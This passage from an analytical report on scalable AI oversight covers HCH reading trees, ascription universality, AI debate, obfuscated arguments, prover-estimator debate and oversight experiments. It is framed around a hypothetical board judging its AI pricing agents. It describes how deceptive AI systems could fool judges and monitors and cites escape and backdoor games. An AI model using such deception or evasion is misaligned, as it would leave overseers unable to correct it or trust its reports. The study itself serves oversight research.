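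Such a tree works well for anything a reader can recognize on a single page. Some reader sees the promise to the syringe manufacturer, and six reports in a row must then include it for it to reach the top. If each person passes it on with a probability of 0.95, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. At 0.99, the chance is 94 percent. Running the tree again would help if the mistakes were independent, but identical copies who read identical pages will make identical mistakes, so someone would have to divide the record differently the second time.

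Space is a bigger constraint. If one reader in a hundred finds something the board might care about, there will be 6,500 items, but the person at the top has room for only 100 at 20 tokens each. The tree works much better for a specific question. If readers are asked whether any agent promised to avoid a competitor, nearly all will report "no", and the few exceptions will fit easily in the reports passed up the tree. Totals are easy too. Supervisors who add up purchases by manufacturer would find the thousand small contracts, and those who add up prices by region would find that rural hospitals paid more.

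### Facts that never meet

The lapsed contract with the backup syringe supplier and the main supplier's plan to close its factory in March are harder for the tree to connect. Neither fact looks important alone. If they sit at random places in the record, there is about an 85 percent chance that nobody below the top person supervises both readers who found them. Each report keeps a tenth of what its writer read, so a fact that gets no special attention has about a one in a million chance of reaching the top. If the two facts' chances are independent, the chance that both reach the top is about one in a trillion.

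A sensible organizer would group related facts rather than scatter the record at random. Putting everything about syringes in one branch would bring the two facts together early, but it would separate each of them from facts about other products. People in HCH can ask questions as well as write summaries. Someone could find the shortage in two steps by asking which products had only one supplier left and then when those suppliers would be closed, but she would have to think of asking.

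Because HCH is imaginary, it could also work without good questions. It could cut the record into 1.3 million pieces of 1,000 tokens and give every possible pair to a different reader. This would take about 845 billion readers, which a thought experiment allows, and one of them would see both facts. Checking every group of three would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ readers. The imagined group can therefore find any combination small enough for one person to read. But if a pattern depends on hundreds of pages at once, someone still has to see how to condense it, and no number of readers guarantees that anyone will.

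### Movie reviews, math problems and novels

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can together judge a claim about a whole text when each sees only a fragment. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

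Ought analyzed 49 of these argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the group accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures come from the most favorable settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. Ought called the method brittle, and with two other ways of combining the same judgments, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims tested.

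The judges' mistakes matter more here than the averages. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations from Ebert's review called the characters "kids" and "brats", although Ebert meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review would have known this, but the clues were scattered through it, and the opposing expert could not fit them into a short quotation. The judges also often failed to notice when an argument was missing a piece of evidence.

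A full review might be 5,000 characters long, or about 1,250 tokens, so a single reader in the tree above could have read all of it. The experiment deliberately split the text into smaller pieces than necessary, so it tested the effect of splitting rather than of length. It still shows that context can be lost within a single page. Ought expected larger trees to help, but its experiment was too small to show whether even two levels worked better than one.

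*Solving math problems by relay* describes a related exercise in which groups worked on math problems in relay. The groups found the problems hard, and it was unclear whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software. We can therefore conclude little from the exercise about factored cognition in general.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built something much closer to the reading tree in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3, a language model that could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could work quickly because they read only the text for that step, not the whole book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have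 cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 percent got a 5, and human summaries sometimes got these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors at each level carried through to the next.

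In summarizing *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook a request for a character's hand for a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that better summarizers might not solve. A novelist may build up love or resentment through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so a main theme of the book never reaches the final summary. The rural prices pose the same problem. The researchers also found that just moving the boundaries between sections changed the summaries significantly. A board that based its verdict on such a tree of summaries might reach a different one if somebody divided the record in different places.

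By 2022, Ought was writing programs to make language models do the splitting. Its *Factored Cognition* primer calls these programs recipes. The outside investigators used layers of AI agents to read the July 2026 transcripts, which was a reading tree in practice, on a record about as long as the one in the example. The investigators thought a careful person would have avoided most of the agents' errors, which favors a tree of people over a tree of AI systems. But they were imagining someone who could read widely, which the people in HCH can't do.

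It would help if each reader could take in a million tokens. The tree would then need only 1,300 readers and four levels of supervisors, and a single reader would see many more related facts together. But these readers would not be ordinary people, so the board would need some other reason to regard their judgment as its own.

### When a group knows more than the agents do

Any reader could have understood the whole of the texts used in these experiments. Christiano asks more broadly whether big enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though no team of humans could understand it. If the pricing agents relied on such reasoning, even a perfectly organized tree of people would miss it.

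To make the question precise, he needed to define when one reasoner is better informed than another. Being closer to the truth on every question is too strict a requirement, because learning a true fact usually makes someone less accurate about something. For example, a director who learns that the syringe manufacturer has never missed a delivery becomes better informed but less prepared for the closure in March.

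So Christiano defines the comparison from an observer's point of view. Let *E*[*X*] be the observer's best estimate of some quantity *X*, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the estimates of two other reasoners. The first reasoner *epistemically dominates* the second, for this observer, if for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

*E*[*X* | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)].

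If one reasoner dominates another for an observer, her best estimate is whatever she expects the first reasoner's estimate to be, regardless of what she learns about what either thinks. Suppose *X* is the number of hospitals that will run out of syringes in March. A director hears that the tree expects 12 and that the agents' planning implies 40. If the tree dominates the agents for her, she expects 12. She disregards the 40 because she is confident that the tree has already allowed for anything the agents knew. She also has to give up her own estimate if it differs from the tree's.

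The agents may know things they never say, so Christiano wants the tree to compete with any beliefs that an outsider could reasonably ascribe to them. Someone who watches a chess program trade pieces can infer the value it assigns to a pawn. Similarly, if a pricing program raises prices only where hospitals have no other supplier, an outsider can reasonably say that it "knows" which hospitals those are, even if the word "competition" never appears in the record. But the knowledge has to come from the agent, not from the outsider's interpretation. For example, a program that prints "yes" in reply to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

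No fixed group could outdo every computation, so Christiano lets the group's resources grow with the computation it faces. He writes *A*[*C*] for the group as equipped to deal with a computation *C*. For a given observer, the method *A* is *ascription universal* if *A*[*C*] epistemically dominates *C* for every *C*. Ideally, *A*[*C*] needs only slightly more resources than *C*. If HCH had this property, the director would have no reason to expect the agents to trick HCH. If the agents hid an exit clause in a supply contract and knew how they would use it, HCH would know too.

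Dominance concerns estimates, but the board wants a verdict. An estimate could supply one if *X* can be "how strongly this director would endorse the rural prices". The tree's estimate of *X* would then also show whether she endorses them. But Carlsmith worried that this quantity may not exist until someone chooses an idealization. If he is right, she can use the formula to work out whom to trust about shortages and costs, but not whether she accepts the prices.

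### What Christiano concedes

Christiano calls this definition preliminary and acknowledges its weaknesses. Dominance depends on the observer, because the group must know every fact the observer knows. A group built from one director may therefore be universal for her but not for a colleague who once worked for the syringe manufacturer. Christiano's own example is an AI product that satisfies the engineers who built it but not a user with different beliefs.

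Christiano also doubts that people would behave well on every possible input, since a long enough message might confuse or manipulate them. He would therefore limit each person to a small range of inputs that they can handle sensibly. The group would then lose any knowledge that its members show only in response to larger inputs, so it may no longer be universal by the standards of an ordinary observer. He suggests judging the group from a similarly limited point of view, but recognizes that this view might not be good enough.

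People may be unable to understand some computations at all. In one of Christiano's examples, a program predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints. Each row stands for some uncertain fact about the world, but the facts are not labeled. The program has a good record. To get other information from it, people would have to guess what the rows mean and check whether the guess explains both the constraints and the successful predictions. Christiano hopes that finding the right guess is not much harder than finding the program was, but he calls his reasoning speculative. He worries more about opaque methods that "just work" than about AI systems that reason their way to new methods, because a group that follows the reasoning can also follow it to its conclusions.

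A very large group could also go wrong by itself, if a persuasive but harmful idea spread through the tree. As a defense, Christiano suggests having HCH check its own transcripts three times and go by the majority. Suppose an ordinary run fails once in 1,000 times, and a check, which takes ten times as much work, fails once in 100. At least two of three independent checks would then fail about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 for an ordinary run. But if a check took twenty times as much work and failed once in 50, the majority would fail about 12 times in 10,000, slightly more often than an ordinary run. Both calculations also assume that the checks fail independently, which is unlikely when copies of one person, with the same blind spots, do all of them.

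### Ramanujan and the experienced buyer

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* tests the idea on the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced nearly 3,900 results, many by flashes of insight he could not explain. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of the results, so reasoning in small explicit steps can evidently check such work. Zhu doubts that it could have produced the work, and no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style. If an AI theorem-prover worked as he did, HCH might never match its knowledge.

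Wei Dai, a longtime critic of Christiano's proposals, guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem-prover and then reason the same way. He pointed out that this could take far more effort than running the prover, perhaps by more than any fixed multiple, because people might first need new theory to explain why it worked. That would undermine the hope that *A*[*C*] needs only slightly more than *C*. He also asked whether an overseer who understood everything inside an AI model would in effect be programming it by hand, which would make the method too slow to compete.

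Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know what facts the model knows, which is less than knowing everything about how it works. Linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, is much quicker than choosing the line by hand, yet it probably knows nothing that its user doesn't. HCH may also rely on an intuition because it has proved reliable, but it must do more when the intuition reflects further facts that nobody can check. If a pricing agent's forecasts have always come true, the board has some reason to trust the next one. It has less reason if the agent might be forecasting well to win trust that it will later exploit, and the board can't rule this out from a good record alone.

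Wei Dai also objects that the people in the tree may be able to use a learned skill only on the sort of input they learned it from. A scientist may need to hold a whole hypothesis in mind before she can sense from her training that something is off. Likewise, a director with thirty years in procurement might sense from a full negotiation that a supplier was bluffing, but not from any 2,000-token piece of it. If a million copies of her each see only one piece, the group loses that skill. Christiano grants that such abilities are lost but proposes to keep splitting tasks, in the hope that the group can work out from scratch what its members can no longer intuit.

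Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer in this dispute, a high-bandwidth one who takes in a substantial input and a low-bandwidth one who sees only small pieces. Switching between them trades one difficulty for the other. Yudkowsky complains about this pattern across the whole approach in a critique that MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, published with Christiano's replies. Each reply seems to him to answer one objection by making others worse, and he could see no consistent way to specify all the details at once so that the scheme works.

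### Whether anyone in the tree understands the quarter

The person at the top of the tree reads a short summary of work she never saw, as the real directors did. Her sources are better than theirs, because the people who wrote the reports share her concerns and will answer her questions. But neither she nor anyone below her understands the quarter's work.

Perhaps the group understands even if no member does. If understanding is an ability, such as being able to say why rural prices rose and what they would have been with cheaper diesel, a group can have it when no member does. If understanding requires someone to see how the parts fit together, the group lacks it. The comprehension requirement could mean either, but its purpose was to give the principal a more accurate idea of what she is judging. Understanding spread over 700,000 people serves that purpose only if enough of it reaches whoever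 gives the verdict.

Suppose rural hospitals paid 9 percent more, and people lower in the tree report that delivery costs explain 6 points of the gap, while the other 3 came from charging more where hospitals had nowhere else to buy. The top person may not know how anyone separated the 6 from the 3, but she can still judge whether she accepts the 3 because she understands why it was charged. So nobody needs to follow the whole derivation, provided that someone understands what the verdict is about. That seems achievable for the rural prices, but it would fail for conduct whose point nobody could summarize briefly without distorting it, as in galaxy Joe's world of light and mirrors.

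### Whether the verdict is still hers

Every member of the tree is a copy of the director with her values unaltered, but this doesn't guarantee that the tree meets the tracking requirement. The tree can give a verdict that no copy would give if she saw what the others saw. Suppose 50,000 copies each examine one price change, find a sensible reason for it and approve it. The top copy hears that all 50,000 were acceptable and approves the quarter. The director would have objected to the pattern across the changes. The tree's verdict differs from hers because of how the tree divided the question, even though no one's values changed.

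This happens whenever her attitude to the whole is more than the sum of her attitudes to the parts. If she objected to each price change by some amount and cared only about the total, the tree could add up the amounts and lose nothing. But she objects to the pattern and not to any single change, so every copy reports no objection. The remedy is for the copies to send facts upward and leave the judging to the top. Even then, the copies lower down decide which facts to send without seeing the pattern.

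She may also fail to apply her values when she sees only a fragment of the problem. A director who has defended small hospitals for twenty years may care about them because of the pharmacists she has met. A copy of her who spends 15 minutes with a table of freight charges has the same loyalties, but nothing in the table reminds her of them. Sending some pharmacists' letters to the top of the tree unsummarized can reduce this risk, but it leaves less space for everything else.

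The board also has seven members, and a tree made from copies of only one of them leaves out what the others know. The board could put copies of all seven in the lower levels, where the work is mostly finding and adding up facts, and then put each director in turn at the top, with the same reports and the same freedom to ask questions. If the directors still disagreed, it would be because of the questions they asked or what they cared about. They could test whether the questions were the cause by asking each other's.

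## Reaching a correct verdict without understanding the conduct

The director at the top of the tree could judge the rural prices without following how anyone worked out the cost of delivery. She might be able to manage with much less understanding than that. If she could reach correct verdicts on conduct she doesn't understand at all, the comprehension requirement would be too strict, and premise 3 of the dilemma would lose much of its support.

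### A proof checked by computer

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove several theorems about how people could oversee AI systems. They also wrote one of the proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Some constants differ between the two versions, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean.

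Someone who knows that Lean accepted the proof has an excellent reason to believe the theorem, perhaps a better one than a mathematician who has read the ordinary proof once. But she may have no idea why the theorem is true, and then she couldn't say whether it would still hold if one of the assumptions changed. She also has to trust that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, because Lean also accepts correct proofs of the wrong theorem.

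A director can be in the same position. Suppose she couldn't follow the agents' negotiations but has overwhelming evidence that no agent broke the rule against promising to avoid a competitor. She can endorse the agents' conduct as far as that rule goes, because she knows what the rule forbids, why the board adopted it and that nobody broke it. Following the negotiations would add nothing to this verdict.

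The rural prices are a different case because the board has no rule about them. Suppose a perfectly reliable adviser tells her she would endorse the prices if she understood them. She has good reason to believe she *would* endorse them, but she hasn't endorsed them, just as someone who knows she would enjoy a film hasn't yet enjoyed it. She still can't explain the prices to an angry pharmacist or tell whether the reasons for them will hold next quarter.

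That might not matter for a check on last quarter, since the board only wanted to know what it would endorse if fully informed. But the adviser's statement is about an informed director, so it is true only if that director has a definite verdict. Good evidence can therefore save the actual directors from having to understand the conduct, but where no rule settles the matter, they still need an idealized director who does understand it. Premise 2 is about whether she would speak for them.

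People who work on AI oversight differ on how much understanding they would give up. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, a person will at some point have fully understood why it is correct. Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless".

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, are willing to give up much more of the judge's understanding. They imagine a judge who has to rule on a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics she has never studied. One AI system claims that a lemma is the first mistake, another defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge doesn't know what a "functor" is, but she can see that the disputed statement follows from three others that both systems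 accept. Irving and his colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand.

### One debate about one claim

The example illustrates *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than either. In this zero-sum game, each system states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

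Suppose the hospital supplier's board wants to know whether its agents misled any customers. One AI system, the defender, claims that no customer was misled. The other, the critic, claims that at least one was. If the critic is right, the debate might go like this:

1. The critic names a rural hospital that signed a two-year contract on March 14, after an agent told it that no other hospital paid less for syringes.
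2. The defender accepts that the agent wrote this, but replies that it was true on that day because all the cheaper contracts began later.
3. The critic replies that one of the cheaper contracts began on March 3.
4. The defender denies it, so the critic shows the judge the first line of that contract, which gives the date and the price.

The judge reads one line and rules for the critic. She hasn't read the rest of the quarter's correspondence and doesn't know how the agents ran the sales department. If the agents had misled no one, the critic could still have accused them of misleading this hospital, but the defender could have refuted the charge by showing the judge an extract.

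The complete case for or against the claim might involve every letter in the record. A debate covers only one line of argument from that case, but each system tries to choose the line that suits it best, so the result is also evidence about the lines they left out. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

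Debate can also check totals that appear on no single page, such as the 80 percent of the firm's purchasing that the thousand small contracts together commit to one manufacturer. If the defender claims that the total is 40 percent, the critic can ask for separate totals for the first 500 contracts and the last 500. At least one of these must be false, or they won't add up to 40 percent. The critic picks a false one and asks for totals for each half of that group, and so on. After ten rounds a single contract remains, and the judge reads it.

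This works only if the extracts are genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if no one ever reveals the coin. Debate therefore can't settle what an agent told a customer in a call that the firm never recorded. The critic must also want to win and be good enough to find the lie. Above all, the method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for experiments.

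### Two mathematical results and their assumptions

Irving and colleagues supported debate with a theorem about an idealized version of it. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means its running time stays manageable as the questions get longer. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If an AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

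With two perfect debaters, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. One example is which player would win a turn-limited game of Go if both played perfectly.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies its procedure without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

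The assumption of unlimited computing power is worrying because an honest system might need far more of it than a liar does. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues described debates in which the honest side does only a little more work than the task requires and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the defender writes out all its reasoning, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks that step. Each side can also question separate copies of the other, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

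The number of human judgments in such a debate stays the same however long the reasoning is. The motivating example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. People can't read every draft in full during training, but they could judge a small, fixed number of sentences from each.

"Fixed" can still mean large, though. People disagree, so in one version of the method the debater estimates what fraction of people would give a certain answer, and the judge's side checks the estimate by asking people. The constants in the proof call for asking roughly 20 million times, even if errors in these estimates never grow on their way to the final answer. A practical version would surely need far fewer, since mathematicians often choose constants for convenience, but a board can't work out how many from the theorem alone.

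The theorems also apply only where a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument, which may exclude much of what a very capable system does. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short in a form AI systems can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

Newer work replaces the two debaters with a single AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods in which that system proves its answer to a judge who can consult human judgment. If these methods become practical, the board won't have to rely on a critic to try hard to win.

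### False arguments with no visible flaw

If the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to expand only the parts they disagree about. But the critic may know that an argument is false without knowing where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*, and they found it in debates between people.

One of their recipes works for almost any false claim. Suppose the defender claims that the gap between rural and urban prices only covers higher costs. The critic has good evidence that this is false, because rural contracts earned much larger profits. The defender splits the claim into two statements:

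- Winter storms raised the cost of rural deliveries.
- If winter storms raised the cost of rural deliveries, the price gap only covers higher costs.

Together these two statements imply the conclusion. Since the conclusion is false, exactly one of them is false. The second is false if storms raised costs. Otherwise the first is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false first half as true. Without information on whether storms raised costs, neither system can identify which statement to attack.

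The defender can split each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements and exactly one is false. A judge who checks statements at random would have to check about 973 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding the false one.

The critic could talk about profits instead, but the defender can reply that there must be a mistake somewhere in *that* argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this standoff with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that computers can quickly show isn't prime, although nobody has found its factors. The honest debater describes the test and proves that it works. The dishonest one says the number has no factors below some value and none above it. Each then says the other's argument contains a mistake but can't say where.

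Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart. They had more trouble with the physics problems in their own experiments, which were simple to state but had surprising answers. For every problem they studied, they could apparently build a false argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. When a judge checks the steps of an obfuscated argument like this, almost all of them are right, compared with all of them in an honest argument. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step just to favor the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

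This evidence is limited. When a reader asked whether other experts could have found the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The debaters also had only ordinary human skill at finding mistakes. Still, the board has more reason to worry than the physicists did, because a real dispute about a quarter's prices would involve many facts that neither system has.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument if it is either not too long for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

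### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to make use of robust arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each of these is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw as the critic did. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the two systems continue with that smaller claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. The further off the estimator was, the larger the prover's reward.

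Suppose one of the 1,024 statements is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator assigns each statement a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Whichever statement the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by about a tenth of a percentage point. The prover therefore earns almost nothing, even if the estimator has no information about storms.

The same tactic could also work against an honest prover. If a correct argument depends on every one of its 1,024 steps, small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. So the researchers require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each smaller answer has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong. An argument with a low *ρ* tolerates scattered mistakes.

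Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found that it works, in a case where two thirds of them did. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to turn out wrong, which gives *ρ* = 4.

The same calculation, which is original to this report, gives very different results for different claims about the hospital supplier. It treats each claim as a single step with many smaller claims under it.

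| True claim about the quarter | What would overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of purchasing goes to one manufacturer (the true figure is 80 percent, over 1,000 equal contracts) | Mistakes about 375 contracts | 2.7 |
| At least 90 percent of letters to customers were accurate (99 percent were) | Mistakes about 1 in 11 accurate letters | 11 |
| At least 98 percent of letters to customers were accurate (99 percent were) | Mistakes about 1 in 99 accurate letters | 99 |
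| No customer was misled (1 million letters) | A mistake about one letter | 1 million |

Organizational records therefore usually meet the condition for claims about totals and averages, but they badly fail it for claims that something *never* happened, which rules and laws tend to require. The meaning of a contract can also depend on a single comma.

Splitting the letters in half repeatedly doesn't help. Each step then has a *ρ* of only 2, but a million letters take 20 steps, and 2²⁰ is about a million. Splitting into more pieces at each step makes the bound on the estimator's work grow very fast. Going from two pieces to ten multiplies it by about 84 million.

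An unstable argument might leave the board unable to confirm a true claim, such as that no customer was misled, but it doesn't lead the board to believe a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only so that an honest prover can win, and an honest estimator can beat false arguments without it. The board could settle for a weaker claim, such as that at least 90 percent of letters were accurate. But the directors could check a claim that robust by reading a random sample of letters, so debate is worth the trouble mainly when each letter takes a long argument to judge.

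The researchers suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and their own method for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For the board, this would mean using ordinary software to check every contract against exact rules, such as a limit on prices.

There are two other reasons not to rely on the theorem yet. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error. The corrected proof shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so it isn't a way to train one.

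### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues ran the first small test of debate in 2018. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. It recognized 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels, and sided with the honest player in 88.9 percent of debates that revealed six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

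These results depended on making the liar choose one wrong digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer, the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. The comparison also makes debate look slightly better than it was, because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever wrong digit worked best.

Later experiments used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters argued in ordinary prose and quoted evidence, while judges gave probabilities so they could indicate when a debate had taught them little. In 2024, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. studied debates between language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) summarizes both as finding that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model.

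Engels and colleagues wanted to know how this changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player 400 points above another should win ten games in eleven. The researchers took each model's general ability from a public ranking and had models of different strengths play four games. In each, an overseer tried to stop an opponent from deceiving it:

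- *Mafia:* five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- *Debate:* a judge decides between two models after three rounds of argument.
- *Backdoor Code:* a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw that another model put in a program.
- *Wargames:* a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

They used the trends in these games to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger than the overseer. The estimates were 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The estimate for Debate was 51.7 percent, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time.

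Results were more encouraging on one set of questions, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Stronger debaters were no better at fooling judges, while stronger judges judged better. On a set of yes-or-no questions, neither side's ability made much difference. So improving the judge may help, but human directors don't get more capable each year as AI models do. They would probably need AI systems to judge on their behalf.

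The percentages above already allow for this kind of help, in which a weaker trusted system checks a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, and both roles benefit equally from ability. By the researchers' formula, it wins half the time against an opponent 400 points more able. With one intermediate system, each of the two checks succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four checks, each succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time. Every check adds a chance of failure, and the best number of checks depends on the game.

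These games are much simpler than a firm. The researchers told the models to deceive, which might not resemble deception that a model learned in training. The debates also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, but two copies of the same system might cooperate to fool the judge. I therefore can't apply the 10 percent or 51.7 percent figures directly to a board, but the results don't support the idea that weak overseers can reliably judge much stronger systems.

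AI companies don't seem to depend on these methods yet. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that the field had made progress in limited settings, but that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. They were relying on what companies have published, which doesn't rule out private use. The July investigators handed most of their reading to AI agents but didn't set up a contest between two sides with a judge.

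### Which board the claim is about

All these methods end in human judgments about small questions, such as whether one sentence misled one customer. The theorems take those judgments as given and show how to derive an answer about the whole record from them. If people judge the small questions badly, that answer can be wrong. Irving and colleagues worry that judges will accept whatever they already believe, and the 2023 paper does not settle what happens when judges are wrong about some questions.

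Debate is most useful when the board is looking for a fact, such as whether a contract began on March 3. But two AI systems could also debate the claim that the board would endorse the rural prices.

Suppose the critic and the defender both know that the seven directors would object to the prices after reading a long report on costs and another on rural hospitals, but would endorse them after studying supply economics for a century. The critic describes the directors after the two reports, the defender describes them after the century of study, and both are right. No extract from the record can settle the dispute, because the two systems agree about everything in it. A judge who picks a winner is choosing how to idealize the directors, perhaps without noticing.

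Barnes and Christiano had a smaller version of this problem when their debaters argued about what a physics question meant. They added a "question-definer", a person who explained the wording without seeing the debate. A board could appoint one too, but that person would have to specify how much time, memory and training the imagined directors get. Carlsmith found no neutral way to make those choices. Once someone has made them, a debate might help predict what the specified board would say. Similarly, Lean can check a proof only after someone has chosen the theorem.

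Some verdicts are also hard to break into small questions. Irving and colleagues note that debate handles several lines of evidence well when they combine by something as simple as addition, but may not in general. Debaters can add up what rural hospitals paid. Whether the hospitals were treated unfairly depends on the size of the gap, the reasons for it and their lack of alternatives, taken together, and it is much less clear how debaters could reduce that question to one extract.

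### The case for debate as a modest idealization

Defenders of scalable oversight can reasonably reply that debate already comes with an idealization, one much more modest than galaxy Joe. In the 2023 theorems, the judge reaches the conclusion that a person could have reached with enough time to check the entire argument. Nobody gets a larger brain or new values. The judge remains an ordinary person who reads only what she can follow, so the tracking requirement is less likely to be violated than it would be with an enhanced director.

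Debate also helps with the stability test for summaries, which was impractical because nobody could try every true statement that might change a director's verdict. In the debates that Irving and colleagues describe, the argument continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until the losing side believes that nothing more it could say would change her mind. A critic that wins by finding a statement that changes the verdict does much of the searching that a director could never do herself.

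This makes debate a reasonable default for a board that hasn't chosen an idealization, and better than approving a summary that no one has challenged. But the board still has to choose debate, and a director who thinks a century of study would improve her judgment has no reason to accept the verdict of a judge who read one extract. Debate also depends on the critic finding what would change the judge's mind, and a critic can fail to refute an obfuscated argument even when it can tell that the conclusion is false.

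Debate can leave a question open when it has no correct verdict. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. On the rural prices, a debater might show that the verdict depends on the directors' reading order. The board would then have to decide for itself how large a gap it will accept.

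## Limiting the organization to what its principals can understand

A board can leave its members as they are and require the firm to act in ways they can understand. For example, if the directors decide in advance how large a rural price gap they will accept, nobody has to work out what a wiser version of them would have thought of it. In the dilemma's terms, this lowers *c*, the least idealization at which the directors understand the firm's conduct. It also makes the tracking requirement easy to meet, because the actual directors give the verdict and have changed only by learning what the firm did.

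The hard part is specifying what the principals have to understand, because almost any conduct is easy to understand under some description. "The agents bought syringes at a discount" is a true and simple description of the syringe deal, but a director could endorse the deal on that basis without learning about the promise to drop the smaller rival.

### Acts, types, rules and purposes

A board can endorse single acts, types of act, rules and limits, or purposes. The table applies these four levels of endorsement to the hospital supplier. The levels, examples and reading times are this report's own assumptions.

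| What the board endorses | Example | Time to understand | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single acts | 50,000 price changes | 4,167 hours, at five minutes each | Patterns across many acts, such as the rural prices |
| Types of act | 40 types, such as "renewals on standard terms" | 80 hours, at two hours each | An unusual act under an ordinary label, such as the syringe deal filed as a discount |
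| Rules and limits | 30 rules, such as a cap on purchases from one manufacturer | 30 hours, at one hour each | Anything nobody thought to forbid |
| Purposes | "Supply hospitals reliably at fair prices" | An afternoon | Almost any means the agents choose |

If the seven directors divided up the individual acts, each would need 595 hours to study their share, more than a working quarter. Each director could study all the types and rules in under three weeks.

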